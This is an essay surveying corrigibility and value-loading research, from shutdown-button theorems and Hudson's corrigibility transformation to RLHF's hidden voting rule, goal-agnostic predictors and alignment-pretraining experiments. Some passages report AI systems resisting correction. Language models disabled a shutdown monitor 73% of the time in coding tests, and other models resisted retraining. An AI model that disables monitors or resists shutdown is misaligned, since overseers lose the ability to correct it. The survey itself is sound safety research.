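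Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy people and takes for granted that satisfaction is the right goal. The robot in the off-switch game can likewise change its mind about what the person wants, but not about whether to serve that person.

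### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to pinpoint the difficulty with a 2024 theorem, which Thorstad sets out. In the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Most of Thornley's six assumptions are ordinary rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, and one is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. He proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a shutdown if it prefers being shut down.

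The theorem doesn't rule out agents that have no preference either way, and Thornley wants to build such agents. They would prefer one history to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. Suppose a robot can collect 5 coins and shut down at noon, or collect 20 and shut down at six. It has no preference between these. If it liked them equally, a sixth coin before noon would make it prefer the noon shutdown, but it would still have no preference. The robot does prefer 6 coins by noon to 5 by noon, so it still works hard. But it won't give up even one coin to make a six o'clock shutdown more likely.

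Such an agent violates completeness, one of the five conditions for the reward hypothesis, so an ordinary reward function can't express its preferences, just as it can't leave justice and mercy unranked. Thornley and several colleagues got around this in training by giving the agent less reward for a run of a given length the more often it had recently chosen that length. In small gridworlds, the agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins efficiently whatever length they chose. Thorstad, who also discusses 2026 gridworld experiments by Cullen and colleagues, argues that solutions of this kind considerably reduce performance. An agent collecting a few coins on a grid is also far simpler than one that can plan around its programmers.

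Hudson (2025) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that these agents would treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. After such a command, an agent might therefore spend its remaining time preparing for a future it is very unlikely to have.

The design also excludes some goals. A museum might want a robot that guards its paintings for as many years as possible. That goal requires ranking longer histories above shorter ones, which these agents don't do.

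### Proofs from 2025 and 2026

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares's requirements across a broad class of environments. He replaces the single function with five separate values, in descending order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

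The weights are large enough to keep this order. If the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10, Nayebi's conditions allow weights of 43 for deference, 23 for the switch, 22 for truth, 21 for caution and 1 for the task. The agent gains 86 points by waiting for approval instead of acting alone. It could lose at most 44 points on truth, 21 on caution and 20 on the task by waiting, or 85 in all, so it always waits.

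The proof for a single decision is convincing, given those assumptions, but the extension to many decisions is much weaker than it sounds. Nayebi requires the safety margins to exceed an amount that rises with the discount factor, and under his own definitions this is possible only if the factor is below 1/9. A benefit five rounds away would then count for less than 1/59,000 of its value, whereas Hafner and colleagues used a factor of 0.997. Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure also rises steeply with the number of rounds.

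The agent also has to wait for permission at every step, which is a small nuisance if it books flights but would make it useless for braking a car. Even if the proofs were stronger, this design would do badly on the cost test because it penalises goals that require speed. Nayebi says that his results "*qualify* the Orthogonality Thesis", since only some utility functions remain usable once designers insist on corrigibility they can verify. But Bostrom's thesis was about which agents could exist, so these results don't refute it. Nayebi's restriction applies to the laboratory's hope for one safe design that can be given any goal.

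Hudson's approach, in a version revised in August 2026, gives up much less. In one example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target, and on the way it may receive a request to shut down. It can also make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, so that the detour is never worthwhile. He then gives it a new goal, which scores each action as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With invented scores and a bonus of 1, it looks like this:

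| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 6 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 10 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts any shutdown. It considers only the score for its next action, so it has no incentive to influence what happens to its goal afterwards, although the score includes a prediction of long-term results. Hudson proves that the agent performs as well as the original up to the first request, and that no other corrigible goal would do better when judged by the original goal.

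He also tried the method on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% under the new one. They tried to cheat about as often under both goals. This result would be expected if corrigibility is separate from the rest of the goal, but following a goal given in a prompt is weaker evidence than following one learned in training.

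The method needs good predictions of each action's outcome. To ensure that the agent builds only corrigible successors, the designer also needs a list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones, and Hudson doesn't supply such a list. His theorem covers only what he calls basic goals, which place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has.

### Whether accepting correction is itself a value

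All these designs make an agent easier to correct by adding something to its preferences or leaving something out. This suggests that a laboratory can make an agent's goals replaceable only by giving up some neutrality between goals.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct openly ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's September 2026 report, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A customer could give a model that followed the code many different tasks, but couldn't have it put completing a rescue above obeying an order to stop.

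The ability to replace an agent's goal can be a neutral feature of the machine when the agent is weak, but it depends on the agent's preferences when the agent is capable enough to interfere. Vanderelst and Winfield changed their robot's goal by editing one line of code, and the robot didn't need to value being edited. Soares and colleagues agree that programmers can stop present systems and modify them as they like. More capable systems could interfere, though, and in some tests language models have already resisted retraining. Engineers could add stronger barriers, but Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent that has no wish to resist.

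Another reply is that accepting correction needn't compete with the agent's other values. Thorstad describes asking his dog to drop something disgusting that it has picked up. The dog would rather eat it but drops it anyway. He explains this by distinguishing what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers under a certain condition, such as being asked. An agent could likewise pursue any goal until someone asks it to stop. But a preference for obeying when asked is still a preference, and the dog had to be trained to have it.

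So accepting correction is a value, but it can be one that restricts an agent's other values only a little. Hydra's designers left a little policy in the kernel so that users could run many other policies on top of it. Hudson's bonus similarly leaves room for many goals. It rules out far fewer than Nayebi's rule that an agent wait for permission, or Thornley's rule that it not compare histories of different lengths.

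A less obvious choice is who may correct the agent. Hudson's agent accepts changes only through channels its designers have approved, and he warns that people could use these channels to serve narrow private interests. A laboratory that postpones choosing the agent's values therefore still has to decide at the start whether the directors, the customers or a government will choose them.

### Goals set once and goals replaced indefinitely

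People who want to load values later may mean either of two things:

Set once: for every goal G, engineers can load G into a finished agent of design D.

Replaceable indefinitely: for every pair of goals G and H, engineers can replace G with H in a running agent of design D.

Some value systems are compatible only with the weaker requirement. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity. Suppose a country wanted an agent to protect human dignity and to prevent anyone from ever changing that goal. Engineers could load this into an agent that accepts a goal once. An agent that allows endless replacement can't fully adopt it, because an approved change would force the agent to break either the rule against revision or its commitment to accept correction. Hudson's theorem leaves out goals of this kind, and no design that allows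 endless replacement could include them.

The exclusion is narrower than it may appear. A replaceable agent could protect human dignity as well as any other. It could also argue against a change and warn people about the consequences, but it couldn't prevent the change. That would be enough for many purposes, but it wouldn't satisfy people, such as the founders of a perpetual trust, who want a promise to outlast those who might later break it.

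The country could also use an agent with a replaceable goal for several years, correct its mistakes, and then have engineers remove the channel for changing the goal. The agent would operate without the rule against revision until then, and could have it afterwards. Whoever last controlled the channel would decide what became permanent, and if they had described human dignity badly, nobody could correct the description.

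## Learning values from human comparisons

People who can't define human dignity well enough to give it to an AI as a goal can often tell which of two answers respects it more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns judgements like these into a reward for training a language model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of current AI alignment and says all the leading laboratories use it. RLHF looks neutral between goals because people supply the preferences and the same procedure could be used with any others.

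### From comparisons to a trained model

People first compare several answers to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this step for OpenAI's InstructGPT, where people ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

Engineers then fit a reward model, usually a language model that they have altered to output a single number, r, for each answer. They assume that rewards and choices are related by the Bradley-Terry formula:

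P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher should win 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher should win 95%. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

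average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Engineers add this penalty because the reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained against it without the penalty will learn to exploit them.

The method does fairly well on replaceability. A laboratory that wants different values can collect new comparisons and train again, provided a single reward can express those values.

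### The voting rule in the reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula suits raters who are all trying to judge the same thing and occasionally make mistakes. When raters really disagree, the fit has to combine their preferences into one reward for each answer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but if raters compare all the pairs equally often, B gets the highest reward. The best fit gives B a reward of 0.31, A 0 and C −1.24.

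| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 40% | 58% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the predicted win totals for A, B and C are right. B's actual wins add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and its predicted wins also add up to 1.4. A's actual and predicted wins both total 1.2, and C's both total 0.4.

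This is no coincidence. At the best fit, a tiny change in any answer's reward makes no difference to the fit, so the derivative with respect to r(x) is zero. Writing σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), that gives:

Σ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ(y) P(x preferred to y)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for x, and the right side is the number x actually gets. Adding ½ to both sides, as if x had also tied with itself, makes the left side the same function for every answer, f(t) = Σ(y) σ(t − r(y)), with t set to that answer's reward. Since f always rises with t, an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

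Ranking candidates by their total wins against all the others is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models follow this rule whenever something that affects people's choices, such as who they are, is missing from the model's input. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation above to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

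B may well be the better choice here, as it is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But no one at the laboratory had to decide that broad acceptability should beat a majority. Halpern and colleagues note that many laboratories reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting, treating disagreement as noise. A then wins both its contests and comes first, so these laboratories favour the majority without meaning to. The same issue arises without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but in an idealised setting it has the same optimum as RLHF and therefore follows the same voting rule.

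### Choosing the answers that people compare

B's lead over A comes entirely from its better record against C. If engineers draw the answers at random from some pool, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

Suppose a language model writes ten answers, of which five amount to A, four to B and one to C. If copies of the same answer count as tied, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B 50%. If the model also writes C in three other wordings, B wins 62% and A 56%, although no rater's preferences have changed. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, so this is a more serious problem for them than for elections, where few candidates are near-copies of each other. Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang have a remedy, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It works, but an engineer has to choose how to measure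 the similarity between two answers, and that choice affects the result.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

### Ignoring a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward fitting against two standards from the theory of voting:

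- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does.

The A, B, C example already fails the second standard, because the majority ranking is A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C. A reward model that can score each answer freely always meets the first standard. Real reward models also have to score answers nobody has compared, so they calculate rewards from features of the answer and can't score each one freely. Ge and colleagues studied models that multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. They proved that for a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley-Terry, there are cases where the fit fails both standards.

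People can unanimously prefer something and still not get it. For example, suppose answers have two features, detail and politeness. 60% of raters love detail, 40% hate it, and everyone slightly prefers politeness.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0.001 | −0.0007 |

Everyone prefers G to F because G is slightly more polite, but F gets the higher reward. Fitting the votes requires a reward gap of about 0.2 between D and E, which differ by only 0.2 in detail, so detail needs a weight of about 1. That weight alone would put E a full point above F, but the votes support a gap of only about 0.3. A weight of −0.7 on politeness reduces the gap to that level. F and G differ too little in politeness for their comparison to prevent this negative weight.

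The error matters once someone trains a language model on the reward. A rude answer with no detail and a politeness of −1 would score 0.7, more than any of the four, though every rater would think it worse than F.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Real reward models also learn their own features instead of working with two fixed ones. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure also occurs in richer kinds of reward model. How often it happens in deployed systems is still unknown.

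### How much welfare comparisons can lose

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from poor families. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need a grant. Each comparison counts equally, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

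Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that users might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

The result assumes that every user values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities multiplied by a sharpness s. (Gölz and colleagues call this β, but it is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) At a sharpness of 10, a user picks an answer they value 0.1 more about 73% of the time. The result also assumes unlimited comparisons, and the analysis treats one prompt at a time.

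Even then, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose s is 10 and one user in 21 values a special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The majority barely care, so they choose almost at random, and every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer is worth about 0.048 on average, five times as much as each of the others, which are worth about 0.0095. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is special, however many users there are.

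| Method | Distortion with no limit on leaving the starting model | Distortion with such a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning (explained below) | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF | Between about s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |

These are approximations for large s. The exponential figure comes from cases where people mostly compared answers with a third answer that the language model can hardly ever give. The rewards then reflect how each answer does against that third one, and can be badly wrong about how those answers compare with each other.

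*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, is more favorable to RLHF. It studies a version that caps extreme rewards, and shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the starting model tends to give. Without a mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is more reassuring for a laboratory that collects fresh comparisons of its own model's answers than for one that reuses comparisons of another model's answers.

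These figures are theoretical worst cases, not measurements of deployed models, and they depend on the assumption that people choose more randomly when they care less. In the older theory, where voters always pick the option they like better, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

### Alternatives and what they assume

Nash learning treats training as a game, without a reward, between two language models, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a model that no rival would beat more than half the time. With the 60-40 raters, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the resulting model always answers A. It would do the same for any answer that 51% of raters preferred to each of the others. If a third of raters rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the model gives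 each answer a third of the time. Nash learning assumes that head-to-head majorities should decide and that chance is a fair way to settle a cycle.

Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single reward number with a spread of possible values, which is wider for answers that raters disagree about. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. They also tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. One of the new models did so for 32% when they used its average score, but for only 13% when they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread. Its accuracy about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

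The improvement came from using the bottom 1%, which gives the harshest judgements nearly all the weight. This makes sense when people object that an answer helps a criminal, but it would work less well for a question about religion, where almost any answer offends someone.

A laboratory can also choose its voting rule openly. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for models that add up weighted features, and it meets both of their standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another, which drops some of the comparisons that form cycles and also meets two further standards. A laboratory could remove raters' incentive to lie by following one rater chosen at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines this method, known as random dictatorship. Other proposals are to train a separate model for each group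 or to maximise the welfare of the worst-off group.

| Method | Result for the 60-40 raters | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | B | Wins against the sampled answers measure how good an answer is |
| Nash learning | A | Head-to-head majorities should decide |
| One rater at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% | A fair chance is enough for a minority |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B, if ranks measure welfare | Welfare is comparable between groups |
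| A model for each group | A for one group, B for the other | An answer affects only the person who gets it |

Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal enough about the mix of preferences to pursue almost any definition of welfare, if the preferences meet some structural conditions. The laboratory would still have to choose which definition to use.

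### Why a better rule still has commitments

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking meets four conditions, which Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, sets out:

- It gives a ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
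- The order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and not on where they put some third option.

The Borda count violates the last condition, which is why A's supporters could change the order of A and B by lying about C. Majority voting satisfies the last condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Nash learning returns probabilities instead of a ranking, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it leaves the choice to chance.

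Replacing one rule with another therefore means choosing which condition to give up, or deciding that a ranking is the wrong goal. People disagree about that choice for moral reasons, and the comparisons can't settle it because they are what the rule combines.

The theorem doesn't make all rules equally good. On almost any view, a rule that respects unanimous preferences is better than one that ignores them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for this kind of training.

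Maskin thinks the last condition is too strict. If someone ranks a third option between x and y, that is some evidence that they see a large gap between them. In the 60-40 example, the minority put C between B and A, while the majority put nothing between A and B. So the minority may well feel more strongly, and B's victory may be right. He proves that the Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies a weaker condition, which lets a rule take this evidence into account, along with some undemanding ones.

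This is the best defence of what reward models do, but it applies poorly to language models. Maskin's inference assumes the options are interchangeable before anyone ranks them. If C appears in four wordings, the minority seem to put four options between B and A, and the gap looks bigger only because the model gave the same answer four times.

### The pull of the starting model

Even if everyone agreed on the rewards, the penalty for moving would favour some values over others. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) for the trained model's. To find the best π, set the derivative of the training objective to zero, with a constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

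r(y) − β × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), so the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to that answer's starting probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists and control theorists had the same formula long before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

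Suppose one answer starts out a million times less likely than another. To draw level, it needs e^(gap/β) to equal 1,000,000, so its reward must be higher by β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap into the share of people who would have to prefer the rare answer:

| β | Reward gap needed | Share who must prefer the rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 99.9999% |
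| 0.1 | 1.38 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.138 | 53% |

By the cost test, this is a bias towards whatever the starting model already tends to say. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original relative odds whatever β is, and an answer with a starting probability of zero can never appear. Rare answers also have a practical disadvantage. If engineers collect comparisons by sampling from the starting model, raters will almost never see an answer that turns up once in a million samples, so its reward is a guess.

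A small β weakens the pull, but it also magnifies the effect of small differences in reward. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, B's lead of 0.31 makes it about 21 times as likely as A, even though 60% of raters preferred A. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, including a small β, the correct solution to the training problem is a model that gives only a narrow range of answers. A small β also lets the model move further toward answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

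Engineers can instead change which answers the model tends to give before they use any comparisons. They usually train it to imitate example answers first, and this can make a rare kind of answer common. But someone has to choose or write the examples, and those choices make some answers far more likely than others before raters compare any.

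## Language models as predictors without goals of their own

The penalty in RLHF keeps a trained model close to the model it started from, so the starting model's tendencies matter. The starting model is itself built from a base model, which engineers trained only to predict text. Some AI safety researchers think a base model has no goals about the world. If they are right, a laboratory could build a very capable base model first and supply goals later, through prompts or further training.

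### Prediction without preference

During training, a base model receives existing text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for each token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

Suppose that in 70% of the training stories about a newly intelligent robot, the robot attacks its makers, and in the other 30% it helps them. If the model gives an attack the probability p, its average loss is:

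−0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61, compared with 0.76 if the model gives an attack a probability of 0.9. The model predicts best when its probabilities match the proportions in the text, and it would predict worse if it gave either kind of robot more than its share.

The model writes by picking a word according to its probabilities, adding it to the prompt and repeating the process. Since 2022 some researchers have called such a model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. On this view, the model relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to people. The same laws apply to a nurse and a burglar without favouring either. Given the record of a chess game between beginners, a good predictor will continue it with blunders, even if it could also continue a game between grandmasters.

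This suggests a version of the orthogonality thesis for predictors, in which one model can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. In this version a single design covers all the goals, as the laboratory needs, whereas Bostrom's thesis allows a different design for each goal.

### Two conditions for goal agnosticism

The LessWrong author porby developed the idea in *FAQ*, a long set of questions and answers about "goal agnosticism". A system has this property if it meets two conditions:

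- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that has preferences about the outside world and resists correction.
- Nobody can describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The best description is an agent that cares only about giving the right output for each input.

porby does not mean an optimiser whose goal engineers can swap. The underlying system isn't pursuing any goal in the world, although it may write the words of a character who is.

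One of porby's examples shows why both conditions are needed. A machine contains InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which does as much harm as it can, and a switch selects one of them. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because its behaviour depends on the switch. But anyone who sets the switch at random has an even chance of getting DevilBot, so the machine fails the first condition. A language model's prompt is more like a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot. (The number is an illustration, not an estimate.)

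porby's main reason for expecting predictors to meet the second condition is that they have to predict so many different things. Consider a model that learns from games of chess and of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces leaks into its predictions about ordinary chess, the loss goes up and training weakens the leak. The preference survives only on the condition that the game is antichess. As engineers add more kinds of text, fewer and fewer preferences would help with all of it.

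A model might also come to want accurate predictions and act to make its task easier. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent did this by using the delusion box to feed itself predictable input. porby replies that ordinary training discourages this. The training text is fixed, so distorting the prediction for one word raises the loss on that word without making the next word easier to predict. If engineers instead let a model write whole passages and rewarded it for each word it had predicted correctly, it might learn to write predictable text such as "no no no no".

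These are good reasons to expect training to remove preferences that make predictions worse. They give less reason to expect it to remove a preference that never affects a prediction during training. porby accepts that a network could hide such a goal, but thinks training is very unlikely to produce one, because the goal would have to survive the long period before the model was capable enough to hide it. That is plausible, but porby offers no experiments to support it.

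The text is also not entirely fixed, since later models learn partly from what earlier ones wrote. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next round of training reinforces the computation that produced it. Over several rounds, training could select computations that change the world's text in ways that reinforce them. This seems more like a catchy phrase spreading than an agent carrying out a plan, but it gives predictors some influence over the text they have to predict.

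porby's most important concession is about the characters. The pressure that keeps a model's preferences conditional acts on the model, and a character with goals of its own has no such protection. If someone optimises a character hard without extreme care, porby expects that it "will probably not end well". A model that has learned only to imitate one particular person would not be goal-agnostic either, because people have preferences about the world. And when engineers train a base model to be a helpful assistant, they may build in the assistant's values so that these no longer depend on a prompt.

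For the laboratory, goal agnosticism describes the system before anyone gives it a goal. porby hopes people will get useful work out of such systems without turning them into strong optimisers, since a strong optimiser with a badly stated goal isn't much use even to its owner. porby sees about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic designs can provide strongly superhuman abilities without immediate disaster, and that the industry will tend to use them.

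### What the training text says about AI

A model can meet both conditions and still do badly on the test of defaults. If a prompt says only "You are an AI assistant", the model still has to continue the text, and it might do so by imitating the robot stories.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the assumption that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces "a relatively neutral substrate". They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the total. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's invented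 texts and well in the other's.

The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The questions fell into two groups, and the invented documents covered only the situations in the first.

| Text about AI | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
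|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model favoured good behaviour only slightly, and the model with extra bad examples showed almost no preference. Only the good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover. This is some evidence against simple memorisation, although the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both groups of questions.

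The model trained without text about AI still had a default, presumably learned from text about people and companies, and this default differed from the other models'. A laboratory can choose which expectations a base model starts with, but the model will always have some.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%. The model with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train away behaviour that a model can already represent. The timing of the good examples made little difference. A model that saw them only in the last 1% of its base training chose badly 15.2% of the time after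 post-training, compared with 13.2% for one that saw them throughout. The added examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The influence of the early text may also return. According to the researchers' post on the first version, *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless tasks undid some of the effects of post-training, and the models moved back towards their earlier rates of bad choices.

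The results are less clear for larger models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers added the documents after pretraining, then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests of conversation, models given good or bad examples behaved about equally well, and at least as well as models given neither. On tests where the models acted as agents, the differences were not significant on average. OpenAI suggests that any documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more noticeable to the model, which makes better behaviour easier to learn later.

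In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked at how easily later training overrides such documents. Their models, with up to about 110 billion parameters, had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. The researchers first trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trade Charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on the task, using 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

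When the motives later conflicted, the largest Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit, and the figure fell to 13%. The reverse change cut the profit model's profitable choices from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the Charter model still endorsed the Charter about as often as before.

The documents also only partly made up for rules missing from the examples. After examples that demonstrated five of the Charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% of the time if it hadn't.

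Together these experiments suggest that the training text provides a default. It has considerable influence when later training leaves a choice open, and much less once later training gives even a little guidance. This is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to replace a model's values, but the original text may still have the most influence in situations that nobody thought to include in later training.

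### Whether base models lean politically

The training text could also set a default on politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training text of three families of open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In the post-training data for one family, the ratio was between four and just over six to one.

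The researchers also asked the models about 239 policy statements, each worded 72 ways, and repeated each wording 30 times. Across eight areas of policy, the models' positions correlated closely with those in their training text (0.88 on average). Most base models already leaned the same way as their text, though weakly. One would expect this from a predictor that matches proportions, but a correlation over eight areas can't show that the text caused the lean. Equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing documents wouldn't be neutral either, since someone would have to decide where the centre was and which opinions to include.

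Other researchers have found that base models are often fairly neutral politically and that models trained to follow instructions lean further left, according to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, because a weak lean is hard to measure in a model that doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), base models gave yes-or-no answers only when the prompt included examples. Training them to follow instructions usually changed their lean only a little, but it reversed the lean on a few questions, such as one about stay-at-home parenting.

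A score near the political centre can also be misleading. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models 300 versions of a popular political quiz. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions depended heavily on the instructions, language and answer format. The researchers had balanced the order of the options, so a model that answered at random, or always picked the first option, would score exactly in the centre. The smallest models scored near the centre, and Debevc and colleagues warn against interpreting this as moderation.

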